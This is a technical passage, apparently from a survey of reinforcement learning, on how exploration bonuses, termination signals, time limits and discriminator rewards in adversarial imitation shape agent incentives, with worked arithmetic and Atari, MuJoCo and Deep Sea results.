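Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison with PPO on 61 Atari games, using one RND weight for all of them. They did at least five runs per game and trained for about 49 million frames on most games. Across all games, a run with the bonus outscored a run without it on the same game 49% of the time, counting ties as half. The confidence interval was 46% to 52%, so on an unfamiliar game, adding RND was about as likely to raise the score as to lower it.

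*James Bond* was one of the clearest losses. PPO scored 13,416 without a bonus and 3,972 with RND. Most of the evidence suggests that the problem was the size of the bonus relative to the task reward, rather than novelty distracting the agent. When Chen and colleagues rescaled the task reward by a running measure of its spread, the RND agent scored 13,474. Among the bonus weights they tried, a large bonus also did better than a small one, even though the game is supposed to be easy to explore. In Ali Taïga and colleagues' experiments with Rainbow, every bonus raised the *James Bond* score.

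The results were reversed in *Chopper Command*, where RND raised PPO's score from 8,225 to 9,466 but sharply lowered Rainbow's. Whether a bonus hurts therefore depends on the learning algorithm and the size of the bonus relative to the game's reward, as well as on how easy the game is to explore.

Rescaling the task reward doesn't always work, though it is easy and seems worth doing. On *Elevator Action*, PPO scored 45,704 without a bonus, 9,778 with RND and only 12,121 with RND and a rescaled task reward. Chen and colleagues tried several bonus weights on six games, and no single weight gave a consistent improvement. A bonus about as large as the task reward helped on *James Bond* and hurt on *Yars' Revenge*.

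### EIPO: a constraint on lost reward

Chen and colleagues' own remedy is Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), which adjusts the weight during training. The idea is to let the agent enjoy the bonus only if it gives up no task reward. Formally, EIPO looks for the policy with the highest mixed return, subject to the constraint

J_E(mixed policy) = max J_E(any policy)

where J_E is the expected extrinsic return. In the corridor example, this rules out every trip down the side corridor, since each one costs a point. If two routes led to the same task reward, the agent could still take the more novel one.

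Nobody knows the right-hand side before the agent has solved the task, so EIPO replaces it with the return of a second policy that the agent trains at the same time.

1. Keep two policies. The extrinsic policy aims only for task reward, and the mixed policy aims for task reward and bonus together. They share most of a neural network.
2. Give the mixed policy the reward (1 + α)e + i, where α is a multiplier that starts at 0.5. A larger α makes task reward count for more.
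3. Let the mixed policy play, and use its experience to improve the extrinsic policy. In this way the extrinsic policy can learn from rewards that the bonus helped to find.
4. When progress stalls, swap roles. The extrinsic policy plays, and its experience trains the mixed policy.
5. At the end of that stage, estimate how much task reward each policy earns and update the multiplier: α ← α − 0.005 × [J_E(mixed) − J_E(extrinsic)]. Then return to step 3.

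If the mixed policy earns less task reward than the extrinsic one, the bracket is negative and α rises, which reduces the bonus's weight. If the mixed policy earns more, α falls and the bonus's weight increases. The bonus has 1/1.5 = 0.67 times the weight of the task reward at α = 0.5, and 0.2 times at α = 4. In the grid world with the red dots, α fell for roughly the first half-million steps, levelled off while the agent was finding the goal, and rose after about a million.

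On the 61 Atari games, an EIPO run beat a run without a bonus 65% of the time (confidence interval 62% to 67%), compared with 49% for RND. EIPO scored 15,352 on *James Bond*. The table shows mean scores on some other games, chosen to include both its best results and weaker ones.

| Game | No bonus | RND | RND, rescaled task reward | EIPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,485 |
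| *Venture* | 102 | 1,150 | 1,349 | 1,146 |
| *Star Gunner* | 21,036 | 16,395 | 16,885 | 50,798 |
| *Elevator Action* | 45,704 | 9,778 | 12,121 | 48,303 |
| *Crazy Climber* | 151,203 | 147,677 | 135,970 | 137,036 |
| *Gopher* | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 | 4,929 |

EIPO recovers the whole loss on *Elevator Action* and keeps the benefit on *Montezuma's Revenge*. On *Crazy Climber* and *Gopher*, its mean is below that of the agent without a bonus. With so few runs, those gaps could be noise, but they are a reason not to assume that "65% of the time" means EIPO is harmless.

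Chen and colleagues also report that EIPO does at least as well as RND on the 30 games where RND helps. The mean score is 436 times PPO's for EIPO and 385 times for RND, but nearly all of both averages comes from *Montezuma's Revenge*, because PPO scores close to zero there. The medians are 1.13 for EIPO and 1.22 for RND, so EIPO loses a little of the benefit on a typical game in this group.

The exact constraint would guarantee that the agent loses no task reward, but the algorithm only approximates it. The algorithm uses the extrinsic policy in place of the best possible policy, so the constraint is easy to satisfy if the extrinsic policy is poor. It also reuses one policy's experience to train the other, on the assumption that the two behave similarly. When Chen and colleagues swapped RND for curiosity without changing EIPO's settings, the gains became less consistent. On *Enduro*, the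 game where curiosity had ruined Rainbow's performance, EIPO couldn't completely remove the bonus's effect.

### Fading and separate policies

A simpler remedy is to fade the bonus out on a schedule. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes and tests one such method, Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES), which multiplies the bonus return by a coefficient that starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after every episode. With C = 10,000, the bonus has half its strength after 5,000 episodes and none after 10,000. From then on the agent trains on the task reward alone, so the final objective is unbiased.

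That guarantee covers the agent's final objective but not whether the agent achieves it. In the example with 5,000 side corridors, the schedule would end early a detour that otherwise lasts 40,000 episodes. But if the agent needed 15,000 episodes of novelty-seeking to find its first reward, the bonus would vanish too soon. The designer has to guess C before knowing how hard the task is.

A fixed schedule also assumes that exploration matters most at the beginning. Chen and colleagues found that α rose over training in most games, which fits the assumption, but fell in some. On *Carnival* the score jumped late in training as the bonus regained weight. RND with a fading bonus did better than plain RND overall, and EIPO beat the fading version in 59% of comparisons.

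Another approach trains one policy to explore and a second to do the task. The task policy learns from the explorer's experience but counts only extrinsic reward, so the bonus never biases its objective. But an explorer that spends its time in places irrelevant to the task collects little useful data, and the task policy may have to choose between actions that the explorer rarely tried.

Chen and colleagues tested a version of this idea that penalises the exploring policy for straying from the task policy. It scored 14,996 on *James Bond* and 42,300 on *Star Gunner*, well above PPO without a bonus, but 0 on *Montezuma's Revenge*. A plausible reason is that the task policy had found no reward there, so the penalty kept the explorer close to a policy that had learned nothing useful. Because the penalty is specific to this version, the result doesn't show that separate policies fail in general.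 GowU, which also separates exploration from learning the task, does very well on the same game.

### Bonuses that cancel out

The strongest guarantee comes from a theorem about reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide learning. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an episode of N steps, the discounted sum of these terms is

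(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

because everything in between cancels. If the potential is zero once the episode has ended, the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent's choices can't affect that number, so the extra reward can't change which policy is best. As Yuan points out, exploration bonuses may not have this form. A count bonus depends on everything the agent has done so far, and the theorem in its basic version needs a fixed function of the state.

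*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends the theorem to potentials that depend on other variables and gives methods for converting any bonus into a suitable form. In the simplest conversion, the agent receives its bonuses as usual, then loses them all at the last step of the episode. On its first trip down the side corridor, it would collect 3 and then lose 3, for a total of 0, compared with 1 for completing the task.

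The example also shows the drawback of the guarantee. Once an agent's value estimates are accurate, they include the deduction, so the agent has no incentive to enter the corridor. The bonus can influence the agent only until the deduction has propagated back through those estimates.

In long episodes, discounting can make the deduction far larger than the bonus it cancels. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 at the start of a 1,000-step episode requires a deduction of about 2,300 at the end. A variant, Generalized Reward Matching, deducts each bonus after a fixed delay instead. With a delay of ten steps, the deduction for a bonus of 0.1 is only 0.11, but the bonus can encourage the agent for only those ten steps, and with no delay it would be cancelled immediately.

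Forbes and colleagues tested these conversions and PIES on *Montezuma's Revenge* and report that none beat an agent trained with RND alone. All of them protect the best policy, but this is of little use if the agent never gets close to learning that policy.

Their alternative, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), changes a bonus only when the bonus would alter which action is best. Suppose the agent knows that the task path is worth 1 and the corridor is worth nothing without its bonus. ADOPS then trims the bonus until the corridor is worth just under 1, so the agent keeps some incentive to explore it but still prefers the task path. Unlike the earlier conversions, ADOPS allows total bonuses to depend on the agent's actions and doesn't require tasks to come in episodes. Forbes and colleagues report that ADOPS outperformed plain RND on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

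The proof assumes that the agent has the true values of its actions under an optimal policy. In practice ADOPS uses estimates from the agent's value networks, and before the first reward those estimates contain no information about the task. Bonuses help on *Montezuma's Revenge* even without ADOPS, so a good score there doesn't show that ADOPS prevents losses on games like *Elevator Action*.

In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) apply potentials to the agent's knowledge instead of its position. They treat learning as a decision problem whose state includes what the agent has found out so far. For example, the potential could be the fraction of a maze's rooms that the agent has entered. The agent would then earn a bonus for entering a new room but not for shuttling between two old ones. Because the potential can't exceed 1, the agent can't keep collecting large bonuses forever.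 Lidayan and colleagues prove that bounded potentials that never decrease resist reward hacking, by which they mean settling on behaviour that scores well on the combined reward at the expense of the real one. Their demonstration for ordinary reinforcement learning uses Mountain Car, a small task in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley.

All these proofs concern the policy the agent should end up with, and none of them shows that an agent with a bonus will learn as fast as one without it. If the agent needs ten times as many frames to reach the right policy, a designer with a limited training budget may have to stop training before it gets there.

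### Learning the weight from the reward

EIPO automatically sets one bonus weight for the whole game at any given time. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a small network to choose a separate weight for each state. Their method, ACWI, rewards the network when large weighted bonuses tend to come before large task rewards. For example, the weight near a locked door goes up if novelty there is usually followed by success. It goes down in a side corridor where novelty leads nowhere, but never below a fixed minimum.

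Nguyen and Nguyen compared ACWI with five fixed weights for a curiosity bonus on five MiniGrid tasks, with five runs per setting. They report that ACWI learned faster early on and varied less between runs on four of the tasks, which involve doors, keys or boxes. In two door tasks where they examined ACWI's weights closely, most had fallen close to the minimum by the end of training, so the agent had in effect learned its own schedule for fading out the bonus.

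ACWI had no clear advantage in the fifth task, a large empty room with a goal square. Nearly every return is zero until the agent reaches the goal, so there was little variation in return for the bonus to correlate with, and the weights stayed close to their starting value. Any method that learns the weight from task reward has this limitation, because the agent needs some reward before it can tell useful novelty from useless novelty. All five tasks have sparse rewards, so the results don't show whether ACWI would prevent the losses that bonuses cause in games where points come easily.

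## What the end of an episode tells the agent

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 at every time step, whatever it does, until the episode ends. The reward contains no information about the task, but it still gives the agent something to aim for. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an episode of n steps returns

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − 0.99ⁿ)/0.01

With a reward of +1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that dies at step 20 gets a return of 18.2, one that dies at step 200 gets 86.6, and one that never dies gets 100. If the reward is −1 per step, the returns are −18.2, −86.6 and −100. The agent with the positive reward therefore learns to stay alive, while the agent with the negative reward learns to end the episode as soon as it can.

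These preferences arise because the agent receives zero reward after it enters the absorbing state that ends an episode, which is worse than +1 per step and better than −1. If the absorbing state also gave 1 per step, every episode would return 100 and the agent would have no reason to prefer a long one. A designer can add the same constant to every reward without changing which policy is best in a task that never ends, but doing so may reverse the agent's behaviour in a task that can end early.

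The learner detects the end of an episode from a single bit, the termination signal, usually called "done" in code. When the signal is on, Q-learning omits the next state's value from the target for its estimate. With a reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and an estimated next-state value of 99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 99 = 99.01 if the signal is off and 1 if it is on.

The usual exploration bonuses, based on visit counts or squared errors, can't be negative. If the return stops at death, an agent that maximises one of these bonuses is rewarded for surviving as well as for finding novelty. Even a broken bonus, stuck at 0.1 everywhere, would teach it to avoid dying.

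In some games, staying alive is most of the skill. In *Breakout*, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, scores points for each brick, and loses a life by missing the ball. In their large-scale curiosity study, Burda and colleagues note that a reward of +1 per step alive and 0 on death is enough for a high score in *Breakout*, since a longer game means more bricks. They removed the end-of-episode signal from their experiments with purely curious agents because otherwise they couldn't have separated its effect from that of exploration.

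### The signal and the reset

When an agent dies in a game, the termination signal cuts off its return and the reset sends it back to the start. An experimenter can remove the termination signal by continuing the return across resets, so that the step from the last screen of one game to the first screen of the next counts as an ordinary transition. The reset still sends the agent back to the start, where the novelty bonus is usually lowest.

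Suppose an agent has reached the frontier of what it has explored, where it gets a bonus of 1 per step. On old ground it gets 0.1 per step, and it needs 50 steps to walk back from the start. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the bonuses don't fade. Staying alive at the frontier is then worth 100. With a non-episodic return, dying means 50 dull steps followed by the frontier again, which is worth

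0.1 × 39.5 + 0.605 × 100 = 64.5

so death costs about 35.5. With an episodic return, nothing after death counts and the cost is the full 100.

In general, the non-episodic cost is (f − g)(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), where f is the bonus per step at the frontier, g is the bonus on old ground and k is the number of steps back. It depends heavily on the length of the walk:

| Steps back to the frontier | Cost of death, non-episodic return | Cost of death, episodic return |
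| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 8.6 | 100 |
| 50 | 35.5 | 100 |
| 200 | 77.9 | 100 |
| 500 | 89.4 | 100 |

When dying sends the player a long way back in a game, removing the end-of-episode signal changes little, because the agent still has nearly as much reason to stay alive.

In *Breakout*, the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated and harder to predict as the ball knocks bricks out. When the agent runs out of lives, the game resets to the full wall, which the agent has seen many times and predicts well. Burda and colleagues give this as the reason their agents avoided dying even without the end-of-episode signal.

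The formula can also give a negative result, which means the agent benefits from dying. If every episode starts in a newly generated maze, the start may be more novel than the place where the agent died. With f = 0.3 and g = 1 for the first 50 steps, the agent gains 27.6 by dying. An agent with a non-episodic return would then have a reason to end episodes on purpose.

With a non-episodic return, a bonus whose memory is cleared at each reset can also reward an agent for restarting. Malegaonkar and colleagues use "episodic bonus" for one that measures novelty only within the current episode, and "global bonus" for one that compares a state with the agent's whole past. These terms describe the bonus's memory, which is a separate design choice from where the return stops. E3B is an episodic bonus, so the starting room counts as new again after a reset. An agent maximising E3B with a non-episodic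 return could therefore collect the bonus for the opening repeatedly by restarting. NovelD, the other bonus in their experiments, is less vulnerable to this because it rewards only the first visit to a state within the episode, and only if that state has a sufficiently higher lifetime RND error than the previous one. The start of a fixed game therefore continues to earn little bonus after a reset.

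Outside a simulator, there may be no reset. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) deals with robots that have to learn without anyone to put things back, for example after an object has fallen to the floor out of reach. If the risk of an irreversible mistake never drops below a fixed ε per step, the chance of avoiding one for t steps is at most (1 − ε)ᵗ, which goes to zero as t grows. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 37% after 1,000 steps and about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000.

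A stuck robot gets no termination signal, but its bonus soon fades to nothing because the scene doesn't change. By the arithmetic above, it loses about 100, as much as from an episodic death. If the robot learns this only by getting stuck, it is too late to avoid the loss. Automatic detection is also difficult. Some detectors look for changes that would look odd played backwards, but *REVERSAL-BENCH* points out that an object lying still looks the same in both directions, whether it is resting safely or lost for good.

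### Counting novelty across games and points within them

Burda and colleagues argue in the RND paper that the return from an exploration bonus should be non-episodic. They imagine a player, Alice, who attempts a tricky manoeuvre to reach what she suspects is a secret room. If she fails, the game ends and she has to replay the opening, which is boring but not a disaster. An episodic learner would treat the end of the game as the loss of all future novelty, so it might never try the manoeuvre.

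The frontier example shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose the secret room leads to an area with a bonus of 2 per step, worth 200 in total, while staying put is worth 100. With an episodic return, the attempt is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 50% of the time. With a non-episodic return, a failure still leaves the agent with 64.5, so a success rate above 26% is enough.

The experiments on *Montezuma's Revenge* partly support the argument. Among agents trained without the task reward, those with a non-episodic return found more rooms and scored more points. A discount factor of 0.999 led to more rooms than 0.99, and one run found 21. When Burda and colleagues added the task reward, the non-episodic bonus still led to more rooms, but by a smaller margin, and the mean score was about the same as with an episodic bonus. They think the task reward preserves useful behaviour that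 would otherwise depend on the bonus. This comparison gives a designer who cares only about the score little reason to choose one bonus over the other.

The task reward itself should stay episodic, because otherwise the agent may be able to collect the same easy points for ever. Suppose a game gives 1 point near the start and 5 points another 200 steps further on. An agent that gets itself killed after the first point can be back for the next one in 20 steps. Just after collecting the first point, its options are:

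| What the agent does next | Non-episodic return | Episodic return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dies and repeats the first point for ever | 4.5 | 0 |
| Goes on to the 5 points, then dies and repeats the first point | 1.3 | 0.67 |

The non-episodic agent would choose to die, scoring 1 point per game instead of 6. A novelty bonus is harder to exploit this way because it shrinks with every visit to the same room, whereas the game gives full points each time.

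Combining an episodic task reward with a non-episodic bonus requires a small change to the agent. The total return is the sum of the two parts, so Burda and colleagues estimate each part with a separate output of the value network. One output estimates future task reward up to game over, while the other estimates future bonus, including any earned after game over. The agent acts on the sum. They expected two outputs to help even when both returns were episodic, but a single output did slightly better in that case.

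The two outputs can also have different discount factors. The agent did much better with 0.999 for task reward and 0.99 for the bonus than with 0.99 for both. A reward 500 steps away keeps 61% of its value at 0.999 and less than 1% at 0.99. Raising the bonus's discount factor to 0.999 as well made the results worse, although doing so hadn't hurt the agents trained without task reward.

This arrangement may help explain why the agent often started taking risks once it had collected all the points it knew how to get reliably. It would jump back and forth over a moving skull or step between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stay novel because they are rare in the agent's experience. The low penalty for dying probably contributes too, since the agent has few points left to lose and mainly has to travel back through familiar rooms.

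An explicit penalty at the end of an episode can stop an agent from learning. Forbes and colleagues tested one with RND on *Montezuma's Revenge*, using the conversion from *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* that subtracts all of an episode's bonuses at its last step. The agent never scored a point. The penalty grows exponentially with the length of the episode, and the agent became almost certain of its actions very early in training and learned nothing more. The same conversion had sped up training in small grid worlds, where episodes are short.

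### When the clock runs out

Experimenters stop many episodes early, usually after a fixed number of steps. This gives the agent a fresh start and more varied experience, but it doesn't mean the agent has failed or finished the task. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used programming interface for reinforcement learning environments that has separate signals for these two kinds of ending. *Termination* means the agent has reached a state that ends the task, such as a crash or a goal, and the learner should count no reward after that state. *Truncation* means time ran out, and the learner should add its estimate of the reward the agent would have earned if the episode had continued. The older interface that Gymnasium replaced didn't clearly separate the two.

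Their example is a car race over a fixed number of laps. If crossing the finish line is a termination, the agent may take the last corner so fast that it would crash just beyond the line, because nothing after that point counts. If crossing is a truncation, the agent drives as if the race went on, so it finishes somewhat later but stays on the road.

Mistaking a time limit for death makes a good situation look worse than it is. Suppose an agent stays in one place for whole episodes of 200 steps and gets a reward of 1 per step. It experiences an ending on one step in 200. If the learner treats each of these as a termination, its estimate v settles where

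v = 1 + 0.99 × (199/200) × v

which gives about 67 instead of 100. An exploring agent is likely to suffer more from this than most, because it tends to reach the edge of known ground late in an episode, just when time runs out. The frontier then looks less valuable than it really is.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give two remedies, depending on whether the clock is part of the task.

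If the time limit is part of the task, the agent should receive the remaining time as an input. In one example, the agent can wait for a reward of 0 or jump for a reward of 1, but after jumping it loses 1 per step until the episode ends. The best policy is to jump at the last moment. An agent that can't tell how much time is left can do no better than never jumping.

If the time limit exists only to make training convenient, the learner should still add the estimated value of the last state when time runs out, and leave it out only at a real termination. Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping. They tested it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forwards without falling. After training in 200-step episodes, their agent could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time. An agent that knew the remaining time and trained in 300-step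 episodes instead learned to throw itself forwards at the end to gain distance, and would have fallen if the episode had continued.

A small grid world shows the mistake and both remedies. Reaching one corner gives a reward of 50, reaching the opposite corner gives 20, each move gives −1, and an episode lasts three steps. The standard agent always heads for the nearer goal, even when it can't get there in time. The agent that knows how much time is left goes to the nearer goal if it can reach it and otherwise stays put to avoid the penalty for moving. With partial-episode bootstrapping, the agent learns to head for the 50-point corner from anywhere, even though no training episode is long enough to reach it from the far side.

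Other simulated robots show the same effect. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports that handling time limits correctly improves results significantly, especially on Ant and HalfCheetah, where agents reach the limit more often. It also notes that researchers often don't document how they handle time limits, which makes published scores harder to compare. The remedy depends on a reliable value estimate for the last state. Pardo and colleagues warn that with short episodes and a fixed starting point, the agent may never explore enough to learn one, and they recommend varying where episodes start.

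### Learned rewards that favour survival

A hidden survival reward can also appear when a neural network supplies the reward. In adversarial imitation learning, the agent gets recordings of an expert and no task reward. A network called the discriminator estimates D(s, a), the probability that action a in state s came from the expert rather than the agent. The reward rises with D, so the agent earns more by behaving like the expert. The best-known version, Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL), usually sets the reward to either −log(1 − D), which is never negative, or log D, which is never positive.

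Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) show in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* how the positive version can fail even with a perfectly trained discriminator. Their example has two ordinary states, s₁ and s₂, and a goal. From s₁ the agent can only move to s₂, and from s₂ it can return to s₁ or move to the goal. The expert goes from s₁ to s₂ to the goal in two moves, while the agent returns to s₁ once and takes four.

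For each move, the best possible discriminator compares the expert's share of such moves with the agent's:

| Move | Share of expert's moves | Share of agent's moves | D | Reward, −log(1 − D) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s₁ to s₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.301 |
| s₂ to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 0.477 |
| s₂ back to s₁ | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

Kostrikov and colleagues give the rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. Natural logarithms would multiply every reward by 2.3 and leave the comparison unchanged. With γ = 0.99, the returns are

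Expert's path: 0.301 + 0.99 × 0.477 = 0.773

Detour: 0.301 + 0 + 0.980 × 0.301 + 0.970 × 0.477 = 1.059

The agent earns more by going back than by copying the expert. The discriminator learns that the expert never goes back, but it cannot give a reward below zero, and going back lets the agent collect the 0.301 reward twice. The expert's path would earn more only if the reward for moving from s₁ to s₂ were below 0.0096.

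Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call this survival bias and show how general it is. Suppose the discriminator gives exactly 1 for the expert's action and 0 for anything else, and the agent is one move from the goal. Finishing earns 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, alternating forever between a wrong move and a right one earns 0.99 + 0.99³ + … = 49.7. Looping earns at least as much as finishing whenever γ is 0.618 or more, and in practice γ is nearly always much higher.

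When the reward is log D, it is negative at every step, so the agent gains by ending the episode sooner. Jena and colleagues call this termination bias. The bias can look like success. In two grid worlds where the only exit was the goal, their agents learned to reach it even with a discriminator that always output 0.5, because reaching it stopped the negative rewards.

Kostrikov and colleagues ran the corresponding test for survival by fixing an untrained discriminator's output at 0.5 for every action, which makes the reward, −log(1 − D), a positive constant. They trained an agent on Hopper with this reward and no expert recordings. The agent scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and beat behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly. The standard Hopper task gives 1 point for every step the robot stays up, and episodes last at most 1,000 steps, so a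 robot that stood still could score about 1,000. A GAIL agent's score on Hopper is therefore weak evidence of imitation unless it is well above 1,000.

The same positive reward was useless in tasks where speed mattered. Kostrikov and colleagues recorded people using virtual reality controllers to steer a simulated robot arm in reaching and block-pushing tasks. The GAIL agent completely failed to learn from these recordings, even with 600 of them.

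To fix this, they let the discriminator set the reward of the absorbing state too. They add a step in this "episode over" state to the end of every expert and agent recording. The discriminator then learns whether the expert tends to end up there, and the agent receives the corresponding reward, instead of zero, from then on. With this change, their agent quickly learned the robot arm tasks.

In the three-state example, suppose D is 0.5 in the absorbing state, so that the agent receives a reward of 0.301 per step forever, and the other rewards are unchanged. The expert's path is now worth 30.28 and the detour 29.98, so finishing early is better. More than 96% of either return comes from rewards received after the episode has ended.

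Jena and colleagues object that this works only if there is one way to finish. In one of their grid worlds, an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or touches lava. The absorbing state looks the same in both cases, so the same large reward follows success and death. In three environments with a wrong way to finish, the absorbing-state method settled on poor policies, and so did the agents with the always-negative reward.

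The proposed neutral reward, log D − log(1 − D), is positive when the agent acts like the expert and negative when it doesn't. If the agent loops, the penalties for its wrong moves cancel the rewards for its right ones. With a perfect discriminator, following the expert is always best. The neutral reward also did better than the alternatives in those three environments.

On more common benchmarks it did much worse. Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, compared eight reward formulas on six simulated control tasks. The table shows GAIL's results with four of them, on a scale where 1 is roughly the expert's level:

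| Task | −log(1 − D), never negative | log D, never positive | Neutral | eᴰ, between 1 and 2.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hopper | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Walker2d | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Reacher | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The effect of the reward's sign depends on how episodes end. *Learning to Locomote* explains that HalfCheetah stops only at a time limit. The same is true of the standard version of Reacher, in which an arm moves its tip to a target. The agent can't end these episodes early, so the sign of the reward hardly matters. Ant, Hopper and Walker2d can also end before the time limit if the robot gets into a bad position. In these tasks, the agents with a negative reward learned nothing useful, presumably because they fell over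 at once.

The neutral reward's failure probably has the same cause. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes a clumsy agent from an expert, so D is low and the neutral reward is mostly negative. The agent then learns to end the episode before it can learn to imitate the expert. Jena and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this stage because it assumes that the agent can already find the expert's path.

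A survival reward alone isn't enough either. The formula eᴰ gives every step a reward between 1 and 2.7, even when the behaviour is bad, and it did poorly on Ant and Walker2d. Wang suggests that rewarding unconvincing behaviour so highly harms early learning.

Learning methods without an explicit reward can fail to account for death in another way. In contrastive reinforcement learning, the agent learns to reach goals from data about which later states tend to follow each action, but futures cut short by death are missing from the data. Suppose one route kills the agent half the time and reaches the goal in 90% of the cases where it survives, while another never kills it and reaches the goal 60% of the time. A learner that counts only the survivors will rate the first route higher, even though it reaches the goal in only 45% of all attempts.

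*Arrive and Survive* (2026) identifies this overestimate and corrects it by multiplying the estimate by the share of the future that survives termination, which is 50% for the deadly route. The corrected method needs no information about danger except the termination signal, and it improved both survival and goal-reaching in simulated navigation and locomotion. An agent meant to avoid accidents therefore needs the termination signal that Burda and colleagues hid from their curious agents. The method still counts a run as survived if it reaches its time limit without a failure.

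## Penalties for leaving the intended path

In a corridor of 20 cells where one wrong move ends the episode, a small penalty for wrong moves can replace an exploration bonus. Suppose a wrong move gives a reward of -0.1, reaching the far end gives 1, and a greedy agent uses Q-learning with every estimate starting at zero. The first wrong move in a cell lowers that action's estimate below zero. The estimate for moving forward is still zero, so the agent moves forward in that cell from then on. It makes at most one mistake per cell and reaches the reward by episode 21, whereas a random agent needs about a million episodes.

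If the designer instead penalizes each forward move by 0.01, the agent learns the opposite just as fast, because ending the episode has no penalty and so looks better than moving forward. The agent then ends every episode immediately and almost certainly never finds the reward of 1, although reaching it would still give a net reward of 0.80.

| Moves that cost points | What the greedy agent does |
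| --- | --- |
| None | Searches at random, for about a million episodes on average |
| Wrong moves | Reaches the reward by episode 21 |
| Forward moves | Soon ends every episode at once |
| All moves | Soon ends every episode at once, because longer episodes cost more |
| All moves, but a wrong move sends the agent back to the first cell and the episode continues | Searches systematically until it reaches the reward |

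Penalties can also help an agent that already has a bonus, by leaving it less to explore. Suppose a route has 20 junctions, with three wrong turns at each. If every wrong turn stops the agent immediately, the agent has 60 dead ends and 20 junctions to learn about. If each instead opens onto an area of 1,000 states, there are 60,000 states off the route, and a count bonus encourages the agent to explore them all.

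Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) write in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that in many Atari games, an agent that fails to take the actions that lead to winning gets stuck or dies. This works as a penalty even if the agent loses no points, because it can no longer reach new states. A penalty for departing from a reference policy, common in language model training, also narrows the search.

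### Deep Sea

Deep Sea is a test problem that penalizes moves along the rewarded route. It belongs to bsuite, a collection of small diagnostic experiments that Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019) present in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*. The agent starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid and drops one row per step, moving left or right, so every episode lasts N steps. Only moves to the right are penalized, by 0.01/N each. Moving right at every step earns an additional reward of 1.

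The best policy earns 0.99. Always going left earns 0, and going right k times without completing the route earns −0.01k/N. The one of the two actions that moves the agent right varies from cell to cell, so the agent can't solve the problem by repeating one action.

With N = 20, the penalty for a step right is only 0.0005, but that is enough to make a greedy agent avoid going right. After it tries going right in a cell, its estimate for that action is slightly negative, while its estimate for going left is still zero. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 then goes right from that cell only when it explores at random, with probability 0.05 instead of 0.5. For a simple table-based agent that breaks ties at random, this happens in the first three cells of the route within about 1,000 episodes on average. In each of those cells, the lower probability cuts the chance of reaching the treasure tenfold,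 so the expected wait rises from about a million episodes to about a billion.

A bonus can reverse the preference if the extra novelty on the right is worth more than the accumulated cost. For a route with k steps to the right, the condition is

β(I_right − I_left) > 0.01 × k/N

where I is the total bonus along a route before scaling by β. For the complete route, the right-hand side is 0.01.

How long the condition holds depends on how fast the bonus fades. Suppose the bonus on the left has already faded to almost nothing and the agent has visited each of the N cells on the rewarded route n times. With a bonus of β/√n per cell and a total cost of C, the agent still prefers the route as long as βN/√n > C, or

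n < (βN/C)²

The table uses β = 0.05 and N = 20. The first row has Deep Sea's actual penalty, and the other two show what would happen if it were higher.

| Total cost of going right all the way | Profit after finding the treasure | Visits per cell before the agent gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 4 |

Going right is the best policy in all three cases, but a penalty 50 times larger gives the agent 2,500 times fewer visits to discover this. Four visits might be enough for an idealised agent that remembers everything, but a neural network that changes its estimates slowly would probably need more.

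By this calculation, a modest bonus easily outweighs Deep Sea's penalty for going right. The agent must still propagate the bonus back through its value estimates and keep going right for many steps in a row. Osband and colleagues tested three standard agents on grids from N = 10 to N = 50, with 10,000 episodes for each. Only Bootstrapped DQN, which trains several value networks and follows one for a whole episode, continued to perform well as the grids grew. The networks' estimates differ most for actions the agent has rarely tried. If the chosen network, by chance, overestimates the value of going right by more than the tiny penalty, the agent can follow it several steps along the route.

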